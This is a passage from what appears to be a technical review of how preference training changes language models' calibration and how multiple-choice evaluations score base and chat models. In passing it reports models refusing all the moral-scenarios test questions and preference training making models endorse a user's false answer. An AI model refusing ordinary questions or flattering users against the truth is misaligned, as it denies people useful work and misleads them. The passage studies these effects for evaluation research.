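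The result does not rule out reversals on individual questions, because calibration is measured over groups of answers and changes to individual answers can cancel out. Suppose a base model answers 100 two-option questions, gives its first choice a probability of 0.7 every time, and is right on 70 of them. Training then reverses the order on ten questions that the model had answered correctly. It is now right on 60 with the same confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. A temperature of about 2.1 lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 and brings the ECE back to zero, but it does not undo any of the ten reversals. If training had also reversed ten questions that the model had answered incorrectly, accuracy would have stayed at 70% and the model would have looked perfectly calibrated without any correction.

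Adjusting the temperature has improved calibration less in other models. Xiao and colleagues tested three chat models trained with DPO and one trained with RLHF, Vicuna 7B. They calibrated each model on questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a medical exam, then scored the answer letters on other questions from those tests and on ARC Challenge.

| Chat model | ECE on the tests used for fitting, before → after | ECE on ARC Challenge, before → after |
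|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

On the familiar tests, the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. On ARC Challenge, it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo 2. Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, so they are not a representative sample. They left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent in their tests.

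Temperature scaling helped even less when the model wrote its own answers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 70B Chat short-answer questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA. A fitted temperature reduced the ECE from 0.151 to 0.124 on TriviaQA, from 0.266 to 0.189 on SciQ and from 0.405 to 0.361 on TruthfulQA. But they estimated confidence by sampling ten answers, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the share in the largest group. When all ten agree, the estimate is 1, which a temperature can't lower, so the figures may understate how much of the change was sharpening.

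An error that remains after the correction also does not prove that training reversed a ranking. A reward for correctness can sharpen some probabilities more than others without changing any ranking. This happened in the earlier three-option example, where no single temperature fully restored the original values.

### Which stage of training does the harm

Tian and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to RLHF. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute it to instruction tuning, the earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and report that RLHF added no significant harm. However, the two studies measured quite different things.

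| | Zhu and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA 7B, which they trained in stages | Llama 2 70B and Meta's finished chat version |
| Comparison | Base model, after instruction tuning, after RLHF | Base model against chat model |
| Test material | General text, names in Wikipedia articles, MMLU | TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA |
| Answer scored | One token, which is a letter on MMLU | A short free answer |
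| Reported effect | Instruction tuning worsens the ECE and RLHF adds little | The chat model is generally worse calibrated |

Meta's chat model had gone through instruction tuning as well as RLHF, so the second comparison cannot separate the effects of the two stages. Instruction tuning alone could have caused the entire loss of calibration.

The first comparison does separate them, but its test of RLHF was weak. To save computing power, Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. In their experiments on instruction tuning, LoRA largely prevented the loss of calibration, and the ECE often changed by only about 0.001 during training. RLHF that updates all of a model's parameters might have done more harm. The team also trained the reward model on GPT-4's rankings of replies rather than people's.

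Zhu and colleagues' evidence about instruction tuning is better, since they varied the data and the method. They compared Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies generated with an OpenAI model, with an equal amount of conversation data written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. Full training on Alpaca harmed calibration most. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA after one pass through the data, but its calibration worsened on later passes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that varied data does less harm, and they found that Alpaca's replies were more alike in meaning, though they call this explanation mostly intuition. Accuracy stayed fairly stable throughout, which is more consistent with a change in confidence than with a widespread change in how the models ranked the answers.

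More recent experiments show that preference training alone can also worsen calibration and accuracy if it goes on long enough. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) continued to train a Mistral 7B chat model with DPO, without further instruction tuning. Between the first and the tenth pass through the data, its ECE on free-answer questions rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Ten passes is a deliberate stress test, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary chat models.

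They explain the rise by a property of the DPO loss. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one. The loss for that pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training always pushes the two replies further apart. This does not contradict the finite optimum derived earlier, which assumes that the data reflect how divided the raters are. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the first reply and the data contain both verdicts in that proportion, the average loss is

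$$-\alpha\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This loss is lowest when $\beta\Delta=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, a finite value. When each pair appears with a single verdict, a 60:40 preference can't be distinguished from a unanimous one, and only early stopping or limits on what the model can learn keep $\Delta$ finite.

Huang and colleagues therefore capped $\beta\Delta$, using a lower cap where the reference model was uncertain. Accuracy then stayed at 47.6% over the ten passes. The ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, so the cap slowed the loss of calibration but did not stop it.

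Xiao and colleagues give a related explanation, "preference collapse". Preference training makes the preferred reply more probable than the raters' agreement warrants, and they argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. Part of this effect can occur even with ideal training, which can turn a small majority among raters into a large change in probability.

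As a remedy, they fine-tuned the four chat models on the correct letters for 3,000 questions. On held-out questions from the same tests, the ECE fell to between 0.024 and 0.065, and accuracy rose by between 1 and 4 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier finding that supervised training on correct labels gives calibrated confidence. The experiment does not test whether preference collapse caused the miscalibration, because the same fine-tuning would probably also repair miscalibration from other causes. But it does show that a model's confidence can change greatly with little change in accuracy.

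### Better accuracy with worse calibration on lettered questions

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six recent base models with their chat versions on MMLU, scoring the answer letters in each case. It tests each chat model twice, once with the base model's prompt and once with the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the assistant's.

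| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: chat | ECE: base | ECE: chat, base prompt | ECE: chat, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
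| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The chat models' accuracy in this table was measured with the chat template. In all six pairs, accuracy rose and calibration worsened after training. If worse calibration meant that training had pushed true options down the ranking, accuracy should have fallen. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer with a letter, which base models often do badly, and a net gain can include questions that went from right to wrong. Still, it would have been wrong to infer from the ECE alone that these models' rankings had become less reliable on average.

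Gemma 3 4B is an extreme case of sharpening. A model that gives its first choice a probability of 1 on every question has an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemma gets 42% of the questions wrong and has an ECE of 0.42, so it must be giving nearly all its probability to one letter almost every time. (The paper describes ECE as covering all four options, but these values fit a calculation on the first choice alone.) The two Llama models are much less extreme, with an ECE of about half their error rate.

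On average, the changes to the chat models' parameters raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13 percentage points, and the chat template added almost 3 more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the template's effect to an "ownership bias". They placed each of the four options in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model whether the answer was correct. The models gave "true" a probability 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's message than when it was in the user's. The gap was 18 points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a gap in the same direction.

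The bias appears even when the model did not choose the answer. The researchers inserted every option in turn, so at least three of the four would not have been the model's first choice. The models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the assistant's answers, depending on the measure, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Only one option can be right, so confidences that add up to more than 100% cannot all be accurate. The gap also appeared when the models answered MMLU questions without a list of options.

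The evidence is mixed on whether to ask a chat model for its confidence instead of reading its token probabilities. On TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues reduced GPT-4's ECE from 0.078 to 0.024 by having it state a probability with its answer. Llama 2 70B Chat improved from 0.151 to 0.071, but its stated confidence was worse than its sampled probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the MMLU experiment, Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.414 when it judged the inserted options as its own, compared with 0.109 for its letter probabilities. Apart from the difference in tests, the TriviaQA set-up asked about the model's best guess, while the MMLU set-up asked about all four options.

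### Near-certain errors in free answers

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The PopQA questions are about people, places and works that vary in how well known they are. The models wrote their own answers, choosing the most probable token at each step, and a program searched each reply for an accepted name. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a near-certain answer is one with a confidence of at least 0.95. The shares in the third column are calculated from the paper's counts.

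| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | Share of near-certain answers that are right | Near-certain errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 96% → 75% | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 97% → 74% | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 97% → 89% | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 97% → 89% | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
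| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 96% → 77% | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

When a base model was near-certain, it was right about as often as its confidence implied. The chat models were near-certain much more often, and were less often right when they were. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE rises when confidence grows or accuracy falls. On that assumption, falling accuracy accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.25 rise in Mistral Nemo, and growing confidence for the rest. In the other four models, falling accuracy accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of the rise.

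A uniform change of temperature cannot explain the lower accuracy, because it leaves the most probable token at each step unchanged. Here the first-ranked answers changed, more often for the worse. In the lettered MMLU results, by contrast, accuracy rose. The chat models may have lost facts, declined to answer, or done worse by comparison because the base models' prompts included solved examples.

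Changing the prompts greatly reduced near-certain errors in a separate comparison, in which Huang and colleagues gave three chat models the same prompts as their base models, with solved examples and no chat template. These errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral 7B, from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B and from 924 to 378 in Qwen3 8B. The base models made 63, 18 and 92, respectively. Huang and colleagues conclude that changed parameters account for most of the increase from base to chat models. Their counts support this only for Mistral, and only narrowly, since about half of its increase remained after the change of prompt. About 85% of the increase disappeared in Llama and about two thirds in Qwen. The counts are also inconsistent between experiments, with 1,768 near-certain errors for Qwen3 8B's chat version in the main comparison and 924 in this one.

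Averaging over tokens can also make a longer reply look more certain. If the first token of a name has a probability of 0.4 and every other token in the reply is fully predictable, a one-token reply has a confidence of 0.40, a ten-token reply has 0.91, and a 20-token reply has 0.96, which counts as near-certain. A chat model that answers in a full sentence where its base model gives only a name can therefore cross the threshold without giving the name a higher probability.

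Resampling gives some evidence that the confidence is real. The researchers drew ten new answers at a temperature of 0.7 for each near-certain error, and the chat models kept repeating the same wrong name in 68.4% of cases. The researchers also tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread. Its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.78 in the base models and 0.51, close to chance, in the chat models. Sharpening alone could produce much of this drop. If nearly every question yields ten identical answers, semantic entropy is almost always zero for both right and wrong answers, and ten samples are too few to reveal the remaining uncertainty.

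### Overconfidence and hidden belief

A chat model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer may simply not know the right one. To show that the model treats a low-ranked answer as true, a researcher would first have to compare how it ranks the same answers to each question before and after training, to see whether training lowered that answer relative to the others. It would also help to know whether the demoted answers share a trait that raters dislike, such as bluntness or an unwelcome conclusion. Since training can also make a ranking more accurate, the researcher would then have to check whether the model uses the demoted answer in other tasks.

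Huang and colleagues looked inside Mistral 7B for signs of the right answer on questions it had answered wrongly with near-certainty. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token. The top-ranked token usually stopped changing only in the last 15% of layers. The correct name's token ranked first in 3.8% of these cases in the chat model and 4.1% in the base model, and it ranked below fiftieth in over 35% of cases. Simple classifiers trained on the activations did not find the correct name in them either.

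The base model's figure is almost the same, so there is no sign that chat training caused what the paper calls suppression of the correct token. The near-certain errors look more like missing knowledge than avoidance of true answers. But these were trivia questions, and raters have little reason to dislike a true answer about who wrote a book. The result does not extend to questions where the true answer is blunt or unwelcome, where the reward tilt would be most likely to lower that answer's probability.

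## Trials of scoring the written answer

An evaluator who distrusts a chat model's option probabilities can grade its written reply instead. This avoids comparing strings that the model would rarely write, as likelihood scoring often does. But preference training affects replies as well as probabilities, so a written answer can still differ from what the model represents as true.

### How the procedure works

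The evaluator makes five choices, and each of them can change the score:

1. The prompt either lists the options or gives the question alone. It usually also says how the reply should end, for example with "Final answer:" and a letter.
2. The model either takes the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) or draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A length limit cuts off long replies.
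3. A search pattern, a trained classifier or another language model works out which option the reply names.
4. A rule decides what happens to refusals, to "I don't know" and to replies that name no option.
5. A program or a judge model compares the choice with the right answer.

The third step is harder than it looks because a model can state its choice in several ways. *xFinder* (2024), a system built for this step, looks for one sentence that contains the final answer. In the freezing-water example, that sentence may be the answer alone ("B"), the answer after a stock phrase ("The answer is B"), or the question turned into a statement ("When water freezes, its volume grows by about nine per cent").

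### Do written answers survive small changes to the question?

If a model has a settled answer to a question, a typo or a new order of options should not change it. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the earlier *My Answer is C*, tested this by giving MMLU questions to four chat models, telling them to reply with a single letter, and comparing the letter scores with the written answers.

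They made four altered versions of each question, with spelling errors or swapped words. For each version they also shuffled the options five times and kept the most frequent choice, so that the order of the options would not drive the result. In a separate test they changed only the order. They measured consistency by entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of versions in which the model gave answer $i$:

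$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if a model gives the same answer to all four versions, 0.81 if three answers match and one differs, and 2 if all four differ. In each cell below, the first figure is for letter scoring and the second is for written answers.

| Chat model | Letter and written answer differ | Accuracy | Entropy, words swapped | Entropy, options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
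| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% / 53.6% | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% / 47.6% | 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% / 43.1% | 0.55 / 0.32 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% / 50.8% | 0.53 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.56 |

Written answers were clearly more consistent than letters in the three models where the two differed on at least 35% of the questions, and no more consistent in Mistral, where they differed on 10%. The pattern was the same for the spelling errors. There were only four models, and none fell between 10% and 35%, so it is uncertain where the advantage begins.

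Wang and colleagues also tried PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for particular letters and removes it from the probabilities. In the two models with a mismatch above 50%, the written answers were still less biased toward particular letters than the corrected probabilities. In Mistral, the correction made letter scoring less biased and more accurate.

Adding three irrelevant options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know") also changed the letter answer on up to nearly 70% of the questions in the Llama 2 and Gemma models. Their written answers changed much less. Mistral changed its answer on about a quarter of the questions under either method.

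Refusals complicate the comparison, because a model that refuses every version of a question has an entropy of zero. Llama 2 7B refused all the moral-scenarios questions and got a perfect score there on a measure of bias between letters. But refusals can't explain the whole advantage of written answers. Gemma rarely answered outside the options, and its written answers were still far more consistent than its letters.

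Consistency is necessary for the kind of belief defined earlier, but it is far from enough to establish one. A model that repeats a popular misconception however the question is worded would score very well on this test.

### A large gap on six multiple-choice tests

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of the two methods in an appendix to *BERT-as-a-Judge*, a paper about automatic grading. They scored 36 open chat models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice tests. For likelihood scoring, they appended each candidate answer to the prompt and took the most probable one.

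They also had the models write their answers in three formats. The strict format allowed only "Final answer:" and a letter. The soft format required the same ending but let the model reason first, and the free format set no rules. The models used greedy decoding and saw no solved examples. The table gives average accuracy over all 36 models.

| Test | Likelihood | Written, free | Written, strict | Written, soft |
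|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 65.0% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
| ARC Challenge | 46.3% | 75.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| MMLU | 39.9% | 60.5% | 59.4% | 62.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1% | 42.6% | 38.0% | 44.3% |
| GPQA | 25.9% | 28.8% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.2% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 51.6% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Likelihood scoring gave the lowest result on every test, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that it severely understates what the models can do.

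### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

A model that writes before it answers can work out something it had not stored. The strict format helps separate this from other causes of higher accuracy, because a model that follows the format writes no reasoning before its answer. Averaged over the six tests, accuracy rose by 18.1 points from likelihood scoring to the strict format, and by only 1.8 more when the models could reason first. So about nine tenths of the total gain did not depend on permission to reason.

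The proportion varies by test. Reasoning added 6.3 points on MMLU-Pro and slightly lowered the score on GPQA. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems without answer options, it raised accuracy from 43.1% to 73.6%, which shows that the soft instruction had an effect where reasoning matters. Some models may have reasoned despite the strict instruction, in which case the first step also includes some benefit from reasoning.

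Under greedy decoding, a model that replies "Final answer: B" does so because B was the most probable token after "Final answer:". Scoring a strict written answer is therefore very close to scoring the letters at a later point in the text. The gain must come mainly from which strings the evaluator compares and where, rather than from having the model write its answer. The experiment doesn't support attributing the other 18 points to the removal of a distortion caused by preference training.

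Both of these matter even without preference training. If the candidate answers were full texts, part of the gap comes from scoring sentences instead of letters, which made a difference of 10 points on MMLU for Mistral-7B in Biderman and colleagues' comparison. Sorokovikova and colleagues found almost no gap on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when they asked for only a letter. Evidently, not every chat model loses 20 points under every form of likelihood scoring.

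All 36 models had chat training, so the study has no control for its effects. A researcher could run the likelihood and strict formats on base and chat versions of the same models, with solved examples to help the base models follow the format. If the base models' scores drop as much under likelihood scoring as the chat models' do, preference training is not the cause.

An answer given after reasoning may reflect a view that the model formed while writing. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, then drew several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after reasoning are fine for testing what a model can do, but an evaluator who wants to measure the view it held beforehand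 should use the strict format or compare several runs.

### Scoring base and chat models differently

Some benchmarks now score written answers only for models that can follow instructions. One is *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties. Each question in its main part has one right and one wrong solution.

For a base model, the evaluator gives only the question or the start of a sentence and computes the log-likelihood of each solution, divided by its length in bytes. The test also excludes pairs of very unequal length where there were enough questions to allow it. For a chat model, the prompt lists both solutions with letters, and the model can write up to 2,048 tokens before it ends with "The best answer is:" and a letter. A program then searches the reply for that phrase.

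The makers recommend written answers for most uses because, they say, likelihood scoring can be difficult for base models without solved examples. They make no claim about trained preferences. Using a different format for each kind of model makes sense if the aim is to test each in a form it can handle, but it makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. A chat model sees the alternatives, can reason, and only has to produce a letter, and any of these could explain why it scores higher than its base model. The software supports both formats for every question, so an evaluator could also run likelihood scoring on the chat model and see how much of the difference remains.

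*Global PIQA* also samples its written answers at a temperature of 0.9 instead of using greedy decoding, so sharpening can affect accuracy. Suppose a model would name the right option in 60% of its sampled replies. Greedy decoding would typically give the right answer every time, but sampling one reply gives an expected score of 0.60. If training sharpens the model so that it names the same option in 84% of replies, the expected score rises to 0.84, although the model's ranking of the options hasn't changed. On questions where the wrong option ranks first, sharpening lowers the expected score.

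### Errors in reading the reply

Replacing likelihood scoring with a poor search pattern can introduce as much error as it removes. In their main experiment, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues graded the same replies with a search pattern and with a large judge model that was given the question and the right answer. The pattern counted a reply as correct only if the text after "Final answer:" exactly matched the right answer. People checked 3,212 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them.

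On the multiple-choice tests, the pattern lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 32B by 23.8 points and dropped it almost 18 places in a ranking of the 36 models. Gemma 3 4B lost no accuracy and rose six places. Qwen3 had nearly always included the required phrase, and it lost 23.3 of the 23.8 points when its answers were compared with the answer key. For instance, an exact match would reject "C) 40" where the key has "C". Grades can therefore be wrong even when few replies are unreadable.

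On difficult questions, a model may also fail to give a readable final answer. OLMo 3 32B failed to give one on 1.6% of MMLU questions and 51.1% of GPQA questions. Longer reasoning may have used up the 2,048-token limit before the model reached its answer. If so, the GPQA score partly measures how briefly the model reasons.

Trained classifiers do better than the pattern. One built by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues has only 210 million parameters and agreed with the large judge on 97.7% of multiple-choice replies, compared with 88.8% for the pattern. It learned from the judge's verdicts, though, so any mistakes the two share count as agreement. In *Look at the Text*, the best classifiers matched human labels on more than 99% of replies, including replies from Gemma, which had supplied none of the training examples. The researchers had excluded replies that contradicted themselves, such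 as one that picks A and then describes B.

Even good classifiers may give different scores. *My Answer is C* and *Look at the Text* report the same letter score for Llama 2 7B on MMLU, 34.9%, but written scores of 41.0% and 43.1%. The papers used different classifiers, which may account for the two-point difference.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that traditional scoring often underestimates models, but that language models used to extract answers make systematic errors. Unlike random errors, these can favour one model's style of reply over another's however many questions the test has. The paper also describes a trade-off between strict format rules in the prompt, which make the model's choice easier to extract, and free text, which gives the model more room to reason.

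### Shortcuts in the options

When the prompt lists the options, a model may find the right one without knowing the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often choose the correct answer on popular benchmarks without seeing the question. The TruthfulQA shortcut described earlier, picking the odd one out, is an example. Moving from letter scoring to written answers doesn't prevent this, since both methods show the options. Sentence scoring with only the question in the prompt at least stops the model from comparing them.

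The paper's remedy is answer matching. The model answers the question in its own words, without seeing the options, and a second language model checks whether the reply matches the reference answer. This comparison does not require knowledge of the subject. The paper found that multiple-choice scores and the verdicts of a judge model without a reference answer both agreed poorly with human grading. The rankings of several models changed significantly under answer matching.

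Answer matching needs questions that make sense without their options. Many of the ARC questions that Borchmann examined do not make sense alone, so an evaluator would have to rewrite or drop them. A reply can also be true without matching the reference, for example when it is less specific. When people checked the judge model in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, a third of the disagreements were over replies that a grader could reasonably have marked either way.

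### A written answer is a trained act too

None of these improvements removes the reward tilt, which can change the written answer itself. Even an accurately graded answer may therefore differ from what the model represents as true.

Preference training is likely to distort a model's answers when raters favor agreement with the user. Suppose a user mentions a false answer and asks whether it is right. The reference model would give the true answer 90% of the time and agree with the user 10% of the time, but 56% of raters prefer the reply that agrees. With $\beta=0.1$, ideal training cuts the probability of the true answer to about 45%. Greedy decoding would then tend to endorse the mistake, and likelihood scoring of the same two replies would also rank it first. Both methods would be wrong about what the model would answer if nobody had expressed a view.

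A neutral exam question gives the model less to agree with, but Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju's models answered "Yes" more often after training even on standard test items. An evaluator can check whether a model is agreeing with the user by asking each question several times and having the user favour a different option each time. A written choice that changes to match the user's is weak evidence of what the model believes. If the choice stays the same, agreement probably doesn't explain it, though a preference for cautious or familiar wording could still have influenced it.

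### Three ways to count refusals

An evaluator who scores written answers must decide how to count refusals, and that decision can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose Model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right, while Model B refuses 20 and gets 64 of the other 80 right. Model A leads 70% to 64% if refusals count as wrong, but Model B leads 80% to 70% if they are excluded.

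| Rule | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 70% | 64% | A |
| The evaluator leaves refusals out | 70% | 80% | B |
| The evaluator reports right / wrong / refused | 70 / 30 / 0 | 64 / 16 / 20 | Depends on the cost of errors |

Counting refusals as wrong treats the model as if it did not know the answer. This is reasonable for a user who needs an answer, but it can be a very poor measure of knowledge, as it was for Llama 2 7B on moral scenarios.

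Leaving out refusals makes Model B look better partly because its score then covers an easier set of questions. Suppose Model A correctly answered 62 of the 80 questions that B answered and 8 of the 20 that B refused. On the same 80 questions, A scores 77.5% and B scores 80%, so most of B's lead disappears. A model could score 100% under this rule by answering one question correctly and refusing the rest.

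The third rule keeps the information that the other two discard. If a right answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, A gets 70 − 30 = 40 points and B gets 64 − 16 = 48. The two models tie when the penalty for an error is about 0.43 points. Separate figures also give bounds on what B knows, since it would have scored between 64% and 84% if it had answered everything.

A product may also pass refused questions to a second model. If that model gets 12 of the 20 right, the combined score is 76%, higher than Model A's. This score describes the service a user receives, but it overstates Model B's own score by 12 points. An evaluator assessing Model B should report its own 64 right answers and the number of questions passed to the second model.

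It also helps to separate kinds of non-answer. The classifier in *Look at the Text* distinguishes refusals, admissions of not knowing, and claims that no option is right. Llama 2 7B mostly refused, whereas Mistral 7B more often claimed that no option was right. Admitting ignorance or rejecting every option is a statement about the question, which may be honest or mistaken, but a refusal on safety grounds shows very little about knowledge. When a model refuses on those grounds, an evaluator could report the letter score next to the refusal rate, since Epifantsev and colleagues found that letter scores can reveal knowledge that a model declines to state.

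### When a test rewards guessing

If "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A model that gives its best option a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 points for naming it. In 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most leading tests are graded this way, and that developers who train and select models for high scores therefore encourage confident guesses.

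They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and setting the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence $p$ exceeds the threshold $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is three points, so answering at 60% confidence has an expected score of −0.6 points and the model should abstain.

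The usual rule makes it hard for an evaluator to tell whether a model believes its answer or is making its best guess under pressure. The proposed rule would separate the two only if the model responds to the penalty, and present models may not. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* found that changing the size of a stated penalty made little difference for most models, although its questions had no right option to choose. TruthfulQA creates the opposite incentive when it grades written answers for truth alone, because "No comment" then earns full marks.

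### Asking for a probability

A written choice also doesn't show how confident the model is. A model writes "B" whether its confidence in that answer is 51% or 99%. The evaluator can sample many replies and count how often each option appears, but sharpening affects those frequencies too. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability instead.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's report of how likely something is predicts what the model does elsewhere. They gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social-science experiment would go. For each case they collected 16 outputs from separate prompts. One was a numerical probability, two were coarser ratings of likelihood, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to accept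 a bet at given odds.

They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number per case, the inferred belief, influences all 16 outputs. A higher value makes a positive decision more likely for every prompt. If the outputs did not hang together, no single number could predict them. In the most capable models it predicted held-out outputs well, with a concordance of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. (Concordance is the share of pairs that a prediction puts in the right order, and 0.5 is chance.)

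To see how much a single question captures, they predicted each output twice, once from the reported probability alone and once from all the other outputs, and compared how far each prediction exceeded chance:

$$\frac{\text{concordance from the reported probability}-0.5}{\text{concordance from all other outputs}-0.5}$$

If the two concordances were 0.87 and 0.90, for example, the ratio would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The measured ratio was over 90% for the best models. In weaker models, the reported probability was a significantly worse summary, and the inferred belief was also less closely related to what the models did.

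This is better evidence of belief than a single written choice, because it checks whether one estimate carries over to other tasks. But the cases were uncertain judgements rather than factual multiple-choice questions, and the method measures coherence, and a model could be coherent but wrong. If training had made a model favour the same false claim in both its probability reports and its decisions, the inferred belief would match that claim. On the factual tests described earlier, stated probabilities had mixed results.

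## Trials of scoring with the base model

An evaluator who suspects that preference training has distorted a chat model's option probabilities can go back to the base model, which has had no preference training. Developers of many open models release both versions. Researchers have used the base model in three ways:

| Use of the base model | Model that picks the answer | Source of the confidence | Can the top-ranked option change? |
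|---|---|---|---|
| Score the test with it alone | Base | Base model's probabilities | Yes |
| Have it rate the chat model's answer | Chat | Base model's probabilities | No |
| Fit the chat model's confidence to it | Chat | Chat model's probabilities, rescaled | No |

If preference training were ideal, scoring the test with the reference model would remove the reward tilt completely. The base model usually comes from a stage earlier, before the training on example dialogues, so an evaluator who uses it also loses whatever that training taught. For a few open models, such as Tulu 3, the developer has released the checkpoint from just before preference training, which matches the formula more closely.

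If the chat model picks the answer and the base model only rates it, the tilt no longer affects the confidence, but it still affects which answer is picked. Fitting a temperature removes even less of the tilt, only the part that acts like a lower temperature.

### Base models need help with the format

Scoring a lettered test with the base model alone works badly unless the prompt includes solved examples. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their chat versions on seven tasks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. On MMLU without solved examples, the base models gave the option letters little total probability and were underconfident. With five examples, the total rose and the base models became well calibrated. The chat models were overconfident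 with or without examples.

They explain this by splitting the probability of a letter into two factors. Let $F$ stand for the format in which a reply starts with a letter:

$$P(\text{letter}\mid x)=P(F\mid x)\;P(\text{letter}\mid x,F)$$

If a base model starts only 5% of its replies with a letter, and 60% of those with "A", then "A" has a probability of 0.03. That probability is low mostly because the model rarely starts with a letter, but it can be mistaken for ignorance. He and colleagues assume that the way base models divide probability among the letters is well calibrated, and that solved examples mostly make the model more likely to start with a letter. Writing the options as "(A)" and measuring the letter's probability after the opening bracket has a similar effect, and it narrowed the gap between prompts with and without examples.

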